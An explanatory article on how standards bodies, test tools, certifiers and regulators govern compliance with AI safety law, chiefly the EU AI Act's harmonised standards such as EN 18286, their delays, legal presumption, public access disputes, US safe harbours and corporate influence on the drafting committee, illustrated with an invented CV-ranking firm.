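# Standards Bodies, Licensed Tools and Certified Hardware as Gatekeepers of AI Safety Compliance

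## How a safety rule comes to depend on a standard, a test or a tool

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), a gatekeeper is a private or public body whose approval, licence or product a company needs to show that it obeys a safety rule. Gatekeepers may write technical standards, sell test software, audit companies or make certified chips. A safety statute usually sets a goal, such as an accurate or unbiased system, and leaves the company to find proof elsewhere that it has met the goal. Whoever supplies that proof therefore influences which companies comply, what they pay and how long they wait.

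The arrangement is much older than AI. In the United States, for instance, a publicly traded company needs a certified accountant's signature before it can release its annual report. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the idea its classic form in *Gatekeepers* (1986), which examines when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from, but could prevent. Accountants and lawyers with fraudulent clients are the obvious cases, because they can disrupt the fraud by withholding the cooperation it needs.

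Kraakman was interested in stopping wrongdoers, but the same refusal also stops an honest company. If the required signature is too expensive, comes a year late, or isn't offered by anyone, a company with a safe product is in the same position as one with a dangerous product.

### From the legal duty to the proof

Six links usually connect a safety law to a finding that a company obeys it: a legal duty, a technical standard that spells out the duty, a test method, the tool or hardware that runs the test, a certifier and a regulator. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) describes the first few links as a descent through levels of abstraction. Lawmakers write binding but general obligations, standards and similar texts specify what these mean for particular technologies, and engineers turn the result into software requirements and tests.

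Siftwell, an invented company in Leipzig, has forty employees. Its software reads CVs for employers, scores each applicant against the job description and puts the five highest scorers at the top of a list.

The duty comes from the European Union's AI Act, which places strict obligations on "high-risk" systems, including Siftwell's product. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives a nearly identical example, a tool that labels its "top 5 candidates". It classes the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. A program that only arranged the contents of CVs in a searchable database would not be high-risk, since that is a narrow procedural task. Because its product ranks candidates, Siftwell must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, among other things.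 It must also run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for building, checking and correcting its product.

Most of these duties are performance rules, which set the result to reach, rather than design rules, which prescribe the technology to use. For Siftwell, a performance rule would be "Equally qualified men and women must have an equal chance of reaching the shortlist", and a design rule would be "delete names and photographs before scoring". An inspector could check the design rule in an afternoon, but it would tie Siftwell to a technique that may not work, since a CV can reveal its owner's sex in many other ways. The performance rule lets the engineers choose their technique, but somebody has to decide how to measure an equal chance. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, see this as the reason the AI Act needs standards,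 because without them every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance and every assessor would have to judge each proof from scratch.

Standards bodies, which are usually private organisations that write technical standards by committee, fill that gap. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. The two bodies set up a joint AI committee in June 2021. The committee's first standard with legal effect under the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert records that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and came into force on 14 October. It supports only Article 17 of the Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

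Siftwell can therefore buy one text today and must wait for the others. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), sells the draft edition from €149.80. Most of the expense probably lies in meeting its requirements. According to the summary in BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), these run from management responsibilities and data handling to supply chains, incident reports and consultation on fundamental rights. If Siftwell had started early and built its procedures on ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management, that work would count only in part. The Commission holds that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the quality management system in the Act, although EN 18286 includes a mapping to help companies move from one standard to the other.

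The test method is currently the weakest part. Siftwell might take 2,000 old applications, change only the first names from male to female, and count how many applicants fall off the shortlist. That gives a number but no pass mark. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set one because the tolerable error depends on the field, so sector-specific standards will have to. A more basic difficulty is that many AI systems give different outputs on the same input, so a second run may give a different count. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to define reproducibility as stability of the measured property under controlled variation, with confidence intervals, instead of identical outputs. Until a standard does this for recruitment, Siftwell has to choose a test and be ready to defend it.

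Siftwell needs software for tests and logs, and can write its own or license a compliance product. If it has built its scorer on a language model rented from a larger company, it also needs that company's cooperation, since it cannot document training data it has never seen. Hardware matters when a customer or regulator wants proof of which machine and model produced a ranking. Small companies may not know what to buy. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) describes the same problem under a neighbouring EU law on the security of digital products, where many small manufacturers are unsure which standard covers their product and which tools test against it. A hasty choice can lead to lock-in, where changing supplier, tool or standard costs more than staying with a worse or more expensive one.

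The next step is certification, a finding that a product or company meets a standard. Accreditation is official approval of the certifier or, in a British scheme for detection tools, of the tool. Siftwell needs no certificate for the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, as worded before the July 2026 amendments, providers of recruitment software assess their own systems without a notified body, the EU's term for an officially designated outside assessor. They must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. The Commission can require outside assessment of recruitment software, but it must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

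The last link in the chain is the regulator, which in Germany is the Federal Network Agency, according to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). If the agency questions the ranking, Siftwell has to produce its evidence. On the points where Siftwell has followed an officially cited standard, the law presumes that it complies unless the agency shows otherwise.

A rule can be delayed when something it depends on is late, and this has already happened. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027 because, legislators said, both the standards and the national authorities were late. The legislators set fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards have been published. If the remaining standards slip again, Siftwell will have the duty without the text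 that explains how to meet it. However, a system already on the market before the date stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly, which gives Siftwell a reason to avoid significant changes to an old product.

### Three degrees of dependence

Siftwell relies on outsiders at almost every step, but it could stop using some of them more easily than others, depending on what requires it to use them.

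A law may require the use of an approved tool. Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can order an online service to use accredited technology, meaning a detection tool officially approved for its accuracy. The service cannot satisfy the order with an unaccredited tool, however well it works.

More often the law allows several routes to compliance but makes one easier. If Siftwell added face recognition to its product, the product would fall into the Act's biometric category, which has different assessment rules. A provider in that category may assess itself if it has applied the official standards in full. If it has applied only part of a standard, or used its own methods, it must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor, even if its methods are better than the standard's. Where neither a harmonised standard nor a substitute from the Commission exists, every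 provider must go to a notified body, so a late standard closes the self-assessment route for the whole industry.

Even when the law is neutral, a safety rule can come to depend on one standard, test or tool because buyers, insurers or regulators in practice accept only that route. The statute does not show this dependence. Suppose Siftwell's largest customer, a bank, buys only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The AI Act does not require the certificate, and the Commission does not regard that standard as equivalent to the Act's own quality management requirement. Siftwell must still get the certificate or lose the bank as a customer.

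Buyers of this kind can be stricter gatekeepers than auditors. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, gives the example of Facebook, which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered to hire an outside auditor. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign off on Facebook's reports, and Facebook could respond by hiring a different one. By contrast, a large company that polices its own suppliers or partners can stop doing business with them, which may ruin them. The line between neutral and partial law is also blurry here, because many of the large companies Van Loo describes police others on the instructions of a public agency. The US drug regulator, for example, expects Pfizer to make sure that its suppliers follow the agency's safety guidelines, so a demand that a supplier receives from Pfizer may have a regulator behind it.

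### Why lawmakers delegate, and what they hand over

Lawmakers could avoid some of this by writing the details into the statute. One reason they don't is that the people with the necessary expertise mostly work outside parliaments. A duty to manage risk that exists only in law remains, as Bisconti and Galisai put it, a general principle, and somebody has to break it down into tasks, documents and checks that an auditor can follow. CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, for example, draws its members from industry, academia and civil society.

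Trade is another reason. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), European standards can adopt international ones in full, so a company can use one set of procedures in several markets. But when an international standard does not fit the law, as happened with ISO/IEC 42001, Europe writes its own, and exporters have two to follow.

Another argument for delegation is speed. General wording ages more slowly than technical detail, and a committee can in principle revise a standard more easily than a parliament can revise a law. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe policymakers around the world relying on abstract requirements for this reason, since AI systems develop fast and show behaviour that nobody programmed. This argument has fared worst of all under the AI Act. More than five years passed between the founding of the committee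 and the first standard with legal effect, and the legislature amended the Act in the meantime. But the committee began before the Act had its final text, and the test methods it has to standardise are immature. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also see some value in the wait. They argue that a certain amount of legal uncertainty gives companies, auditors and authorities room to work out what a requirement should mean, and that settling the question too early would cut that learning short. That may be right for the system as a whole, but companies like Siftwell bear the burden of the uncertainty while it lasts.

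Lawmakers mainly hand the standards committee the decision about how much proof is enough. The Commission keeps some control by writing the request for each standard, sending observers to the meetings and reviewing the finished text before giving it legal effect, but its officials do not draft the standard. The committee also controls the timetable, as the postponement of the high-risk duties showed.

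Some public accountability is lost when a safety rule depends on a private standard. A law-and-economics reference text on FindLaw sets out the traditional objection that private rule-making groups acquire power without answering to the public through the usual constitutional channels, and that the potential for abuse may become intolerable when their rules affect third parties. Job applicants are such third parties. An applicant whom Siftwell's software ranks sixth is not Siftwell's customer and probably sits on no standards committee, but a committee's view of what counts as an adequate bias test may decide whether an employer reads that person's CV. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, took up part of this objection. Its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the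 Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

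## When following a standard counts as obeying the law

Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act without following a technical standard. But if a company follows a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the regulator must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless the regulator can show otherwise. This presumption of conformity gives legal weight to standards written by private committees.

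The EU has used standards this way in product safety for decades. Training slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026) describe a division of labour in which public authorities set mandatory goals and private organisations write voluntary texts on how to reach them with current technology. This system covers toys, medical devices, railways and fertilisers, and AI is a late addition. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the AI Act takes its model from product safety, unlike the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. The model fits AI imperfectly. Toxicologists can tell a committee how much nickel an object may release before it harms skin, but nobody has comparable data on how unequal a shortlist of job applicants may be, and the answer depends partly on the applicants' rights.

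### From request to citation

The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which sets out the legal requirements the standards should cover. It sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, so the drafters began work before the law's wording was final. Both bodies accepted, but as private organisations they could have declined, and the Act has a fallback for that case.

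Their joint committee, JTC 21, then writes the drafts. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development. Some are technical reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements. So far only one document has legal effect under the Act.

When a draft is ready, the national standards bodies put it out for public enquiry. The committee told the Council of the EU that anyone with an interest may comment. The enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, opened on 30 October 2025, according to the sales listing for CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286* (2026).

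The committee works through the comments, and the national bodies then vote to accept or reject the resulting text, which they cannot rewrite at this stage. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard a month later. Future drafts may skip this vote, because CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication the default after a successful enquiry.

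The Commission then reviews the text against the Act, using an annex that matches each legal requirement to the clauses that cover it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins only then. It did so for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through an implementing decision that Arthur Cox identifies as 2026/2274. The reference gives the standard's number and title but not its contents.

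EN 18286 took about fifty weeks from the start of the enquiry to the citation. The Commission's review took up roughly three months of that.

### What the presumption is worth

The European Commission says the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must disprove conformity. Suppose the German regulator doubts that Siftwell, the invented maker of CV-ranking software, has an adequate quality management system. If Siftwell has not followed the standard EN 18286, it must explain from scratch why its procedures satisfy Article 17 of the Act. If it has, the regulator must show either that Siftwell did not do what the standard requires or that the standard falls short of the law on the point in dispute. Neither is easy to show for an agency with few engineers.

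Following a standard helps a company most where the statute is vague. Pouget, in *Standard Setting*, gives the example of "suitable" risk management measures, a term that standards have to define. A company that uses its own definition risks the regulator disagreeing with it.

But the presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the law, and EN 18286 covers little of it. Section 2 of the Act's high-risk rules contains the requirements for the AI system itself, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Section 3 contains the duties of the company that provides the system, including quality management, and EN 18286 belongs to this section. The standard requires procedures for dealing with risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists these among the subjects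 that the standard addresses, which a buyer could easily misread as meaning that the standard settles them. If a rejected applicant complains that Siftwell's ranking is biased against women, the complaint concerns the system, so the standard gives Siftwell no presumption on that issue.

The legal text also leaves some doubt about whether the presumption covers Article 17. Article 40, which creates the presumption, refers to the requirements in Section 2, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission evidently reads Article 40 more broadly, since it cited EN 18286. The 2026 amendment to the Act also refers to a presumption of conformity with requirements or obligations in both sections. The issue will probably never affect a company in practice, but a lawyer attacking the presumption could raise it.

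The presumption also does not settle disputes between private parties. The leading case is *James Elliott* (2016). James Elliott Construction had laid the floors of a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The floors and walls cracked, and the contractor sued, blaming pyrite in the rock. A harmonised standard applied to this kind of rock, so the Irish Supreme Court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

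The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body writes it, because the Commission initiates and supervises the work and publishes the reference that gives the standard effect. It also held that neither the standard nor the presumption bound the Irish court when it decided whether the supplier had broken its contract. By the same reasoning, a bank that sued Siftwell over a defective ranking tool would not lose simply because Siftwell had followed a cited standard.

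### Why a voluntary standard is hard to avoid

Siftwell assesses its own system in any case, so if it ignores the standards it gives up the presumption and nothing else.

Biometric providers are under more pressure to follow standards, because Article 43 lets them avoid a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. The standards must be those for Section 2, so applying EN 18286 does not allow them to self-assess. The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, which withholds the presumption of conformity from part of the text, and a provider then needs a notified body for that part.

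The rule has a reasonable defence. A provider that uses a private method instead of the agreed one, which others have debated, is asking the public to trust its judgment, and mistakes in face recognition can lead to the arrest of innocent people. But the rule puts companies at a disadvantage when the committee is late. The Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium makes this complaint about EU product law in general in *Common Specifications*, which describes how missing standards leave businesses with costly third-party assessments and slower access to the market.

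The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, applies a similar condition to many physical products. A toymaker might, for example, make a robot dog with an AI component that stops the motors when a child's fingers come near the joints. EU toy law lets manufacturers check their own toys if they have followed harmonised toy standards that cover the relevant requirements. Under the amended Article 43, the toymaker keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. Under the same paragraph, manufacturers need not choose an outside assessment merely because a product contains high-risk AI. But this helps little until a complete set of AI standards exists, because one missing standard, on logging for example, would be enough to send the robot dog to an outside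 assessor.

The amendment does give some providers a way around the AI committee's cybersecurity standard. If a high-risk AI system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets the conditions there, the AI Act treats its cybersecurity requirement as met. The provider would then depend on the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, many of which are themselves still drafts.

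### Late standards and new dates

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. The standards were due in August 2025, but the newsletter adamleonsmith reported that CEN and CENELEC now expected to adopt them in 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed on what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A month later the Commission proposed to postpone the duties.

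The Commission's proposal would have started the duties once the Commission found that standards or other support were available, or on a final date if it never did. A private committee's progress would then have largely determined when a public law took effect. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The duties for recruitment systems, biometrics and the other uses that the Act lists directly start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts start on 2 August 2028.

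The amendment came into force only six days before the old deadline. The late change rewarded companies that had gambled on a delay over those that had already spent money to prepare on time.

The postponement also gives companies more time to use the exemption for systems already on the market. According to the amendment's preamble, a manufacturer that lawfully sells a single unit of a model before the postponed date can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

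Of the ten areas in the Commission's request, only quality management has a cited standard. The other nine are risk management, data quality and governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Work on some of these is well advanced, but CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, were still drafts in July 2026.

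EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long these drafts may take. The Slovenian edition of its draft is dated 1 January 2026, and the Commission cited the standard on 14 October, about nine and a half months later. The Slovenian editions of the logging and cybersecurity drafts are dated 1 July 2026, so at the same pace the Commission would cite them in mid-April 2027. The CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* similarly reports that several standards are expected only by April 2027.

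On that schedule, a biometric provider would have between seven and eight months to buy the texts, adapt its system and run the tests, which is possible but tight for a small company. The estimate also assumes that no vote fails, that the Commission rejects nothing, and that the less advanced drafts catch up. The last assumption is the weakest, because accuracy and robustness raise harder measurement problems than a quality manual does. The self-assessment route needs all of the Section 2 standards.

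In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment's changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give Brussels more time. In her view, the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Her criticism is fair with regard to the standards, since moving the deadline does not complete the missing ones. The amendment also adds work by obliging the Commission to request further documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. According to the preamble, these should build on the harmonised standards already cited. The committee therefore cannot finish the joint documents until it has finished the basic ones, and manufacturers need the joint documents before August 2028.

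### Why the existing international standard would not do

ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), had already published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. Companies were soon buying certificates for it. If the EU had adopted it, the quality management standard might have been ready years earlier.

The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 a poor match for the AI Act, and their definitions of risk show why. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, and an organisation considers it in relation to its own objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company could run an excellent management system under the ISO definition and still give little weight to a harm that falls on strangers and costs the company nothing.

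ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves more to the company. It requires an assessment of how AI systems affect individuals and society, but the company sets its own objectives and decides which of the listed controls apply, as long as it justifies any exclusions. Article 17 gives a fixed list of what a provider's quality management system must contain, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, monitoring after sale and procedures for reporting serious incidents. An auditor could correctly certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001 even if it had no procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authority the Act designates.

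The decision left Europe without a legally effective text until October 2026, but the Commission was probably right on the law. A presumption of conformity obliges regulators to trust the standard, which would make little sense if the standard measured a different kind of risk from the one the law covers.

### The Commission's own fallback

Article 41 of the Act lets the European Commission write common specifications, which are technical requirements that carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It can do so only if two conditions hold. First, the Commission must have requested harmonised standards, and either no standards body accepted the request, the standards missed the deadline, they dealt inadequately with fundamental rights, or they did not comply with the request. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the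 requirements, and the Commission must not expect one "within a reasonable period".

The condition about a reasonable period weakens the fallback considerably. CEN and CENELEC have missed their original date, but as long as they can credibly promise the standards for next spring, the Commission will struggle to argue that none is coming. A committee could block the fallback indefinitely by repeatedly making such promises.

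Common specifications also bind companies more tightly than harmonised standards do. A provider that doesn't follow common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, but it doesn't have to explain a decision not to follow a harmonised standard. When the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the matching specifications. A company that had built its tests around those specifications would then lose its presumption of conformity and have to move to the new standard.

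This fallback was never available for quality management. Article 41 covers the Section 2 requirements and the separate duties for general-purpose AI models, and Article 17, which covers quality management, belongs to neither group. Quality management is the one area that now has a standard, and only the committee could have written a text for it that carried a presumption of conformity.

The Commission has so far preferred not to use its power to write common specifications. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, reports that Commission officials told EU lawmakers in October 2025 that they lacked the time and resources to do so. The power is supposed to be the public check on a private committee, but the committee has no real competitor if the Commission cannot staff the work. The preamble to the 2026 amendment lists late common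 specifications, which only the Commission can write, among the causes of the delay.

Its alternative, according to the CADE Project, is non-binding guidelines until the standards arrive. These would help Siftwell, which mainly needs to know what the regulator expects. They would help a biometric provider much less, because Article 43 allows self-assessment only on the basis of harmonised standards or common specifications. The amendment's preamble states that codes of practice, which the Act uses for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, also give no presumption of conformity, although developers of those models may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

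### Who may read the rule

Laws are free to read, but standards usually are not. The Estonian standards body EVS sells a national edition of EN 18286, and other national bodies and authorised dealers sell the standard at varying prices. Even the draft costs about €150 in Germany, but the Greek standards body put the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), on its online portal for drafts. Greek readers could therefore study the text before it had legal force, but now that it does, they need to find a copy for sale.

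A company that needs ten standards and the documents they refer to will pay much more, but the charge matters most to people who have no commercial reason to buy. A job applicant who wants to know whether Siftwell followed the rules, or a journalist checking the claim, would have to pay to read them. Standards bodies reply that sales help to fund the committees, and that free access would shift the cost to taxpayers or to the companies that send experts. The funding argument is serious, but it is weaker when regulators must treat the text as evidence that a company has obeyed the law.

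The Court of Justice took up the question in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on the safety of toys and one on the release of nickel from objects that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

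The Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. It relied on *James Elliott*, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and reasoned that the rule of law and openness therefore require that people can find out what the standards contain. A person may need the text to check whether a product complies, even if following the standard is optional. The nickel standard was hardly optional, because EU chemicals law required its test method. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the Commission's refusal.

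The judgment concerned only a request for access to documents that the Commission held, and it did not order anyone to publish standards for free. The Court also left open whether copyright protects harmonised standards, because it could decide the case without answering that question. Under the Court's reasoning, anyone should now be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission. But getting a copy this way does not give the reader the right to post it online or build it into a software product, and a start-up making compliance tools needs that right.

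Late in 2024, ISO and IEC brought an action in the General Court (Case T-631/24) against the Commission's decision to give access to standards that contain their material. They have more at stake than CEN and CENELEC because they sell the same texts worldwide, and a copy released in Brussels can be shared outside Europe. The case matters less for EN 18286, which Europeans wrote because the ISO text was unsuitable, than for any later AI standard that adopts an international one in full. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, so its trade policy is in tension with its policy on public access.

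### Safe harbours in the United States

American states have tried a looser version of the same arrangement, called a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it has followed a named framework. Under a law Ohio adopted in 2018, a business that suffers a data breach has a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conformed to one of several listed frameworks, including the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

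Texas applied the idea to AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's AI risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework.

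In Texas, a company that follows the NIST framework has a defence only if it also caught the problem itself. A company that finds its violation through adversarial testing, feedback from others or state agency guidelines has the same protection without following any framework. No single document therefore controls access to the defence, and NIST's framework is free to download.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, was stricter. To use its defence, a company had to discover and cure the violation and also comply with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, an equivalent, or a framework that the attorney general designated. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which EU officials considered unsuitable, would thus have counted in Colorado. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to gain time to renegotiate it, so the clause is better evidence of how a state can design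 a safe harbour than of what companies in Colorado must do today.

The American approach avoids the EU's wait for standards because Texas lawmakers referred to the latest version of a framework that already existed, which NIST can update without a new citation. It also depends less on a single committee, because a company can choose among frameworks. But it protects companies less. In the EU the regulator has to disprove conformity, whereas in Texas the company has to raise the defence and support it with evidence after the attorney general has sued. Nobody in Texas checks the framework against the statute beforehand, as the Commission does with a harmonised standard. NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance for organisations of every kind, without pass marks, so a Texas court would have to decide how much of it a company must follow to comply "substantially".

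## Who writes the standards and whose interests they carry

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes the AI Act's standards, does not publish a list of its members. Its minutes and drafts stay on an internal platform, where participants can see which national standards body appointed an expert but not who employs that expert. Outsiders have had to estimate how many of the experts work for companies, and their estimates conflict. The share matters because AI systems that meet a cited standard are presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers, so its drafters help decide what counts as obeying the law.

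### How the committee works

The national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, hold the votes, and their delegations take strategic decisions at plenary meetings. The thirteenth plenary, in Copenhagen in November 2025, drew about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Individual experts write the drafts in five working groups. One advises on strategy. The other four cover operational matters such as risk management, engineering matters such as data and bias, societal matters such as human oversight, and cybersecurity.

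Suppose Siftwell, the invented CV-ranking company, wants the bias standard to accept its first-name test. It would first join DIN and pay the membership fee. DIN could then appoint one of Siftwell's engineers to the working group on engineering, where she would speak for herself and her employer. She would propose a clause, and the others would comment until the group reached consensus, which doesn't require unanimity, only that no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. When the draft came to a vote, DIN would cast the German vote, following a position agreed in its "mirror committee", a national group that shadows the European one. Siftwell would have one voice among many on that committee.

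Reaching agreement takes time, and in December 2025 the experts on the risk management standard were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

Commission officials attend without a vote. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers, five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the experts, who know that the Commission can refuse to cite the finished text. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with their scope and level of detail. When the Commission later listed the weaknesses of the cybersecurity draft, the team drafting it began a comprehensive rewrite. The political scientists Hennessy and Mügge see a dilemma behind this involvement, because the EU has strong reasons to leave detailed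 rules to private bodies but the details are too political for it to give up control.

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, participants should not pass working documents to outsiders. The code of conduct also tells them not to reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, when using information missing from the official minutes, unless the people concerned consent. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes the ban but omits these limits. The full rule is close to the custom at many private meetings, where people may repeat what they heard without saying who said it. But the minutes are not public either, so the limits help outsiders little, and one participant believed the rules forbade even discussing who was on the committee.

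For a small organisation, the fee is probably a minor part of the burden. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and ETUC's representative said that following the work was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, contrasts groups that lack time and money with Big Tech staff who attend for up to 80 hours a week. That figure is believable only as a total for several employees, but the comparison here depends on the total. Siftwell would also be paying for a standard that helps its competitors just as much.

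### Where influence enters

Whoever submits the first draft of a standard has an advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a project often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

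JTC 21 often starts from an international standard. By late 2024, more than a third of its drafts closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of these texts, and six worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. The European groups representing consumers and workers have no automatic seat on the international committee, so they may first see a text after others have settled most of it.

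The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 gives some idea of how much this advantage matters. A Microsoft employee edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard. The Commission found the text unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some participants suspect the companies wanted the delay. That is hard to prove, and a company that only wanted one management system for all its markets would have argued the same way.

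Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Chairs and heads of delegation have less formal power than their titles suggest, because a head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed. According to one JTC 21 expert, a delegate can still abstain in a way that prompts everyone else to object, or ask for clarification at a well-chosen moment. Small firms also hold a leadership post through their European association, Small Business Standards, which leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

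Corporate Europe Observatory also objects that Microsoft hosted the Dublin plenary in February 2024 and that Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. A meeting's venue is weak evidence of influence over the text of a standard, and the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that national bodies take turns as host and choose the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

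Turnout probably matters more than any of this. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do the writing, although such committees can have more than a hundred members on paper. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and send someone through each. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands for the same view, then realising they all had the same line manager. Under a consensus rule, objections from seven such colleagues would look like sustained opposition from seven countries.

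Companies are likely to use this influence to ask for standards that require procedures rather than results. Such a standard might require Siftwell to document how it tested for bias, and Siftwell could comply with a careful report even if its product were biased. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements, and that process standards make outcomes harder to enforce. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, similarly worry that industry's role in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision.

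A procedural clause is weak evidence that companies captured the committee. An independent committee might have written the same clause because, as Bisconti and Galisai note, no single pass mark suits every field.

### Two counts of one committee

To find members of JTC 21, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name and added people whom other users' posts or conference pages linked to the committee. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 were outside these groups.

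The sample is incomplete, since the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts at the time and ITU gives a figure of over 300. It probably also contains too many consultants, because they can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, which civil servants gain nothing by doing. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to assume a bias in who mentions the committee online.

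The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, led by ETUC, sent out on 14 March 2025, asking participants about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represent. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission's reply included neither the response rate nor the size of each group. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer.

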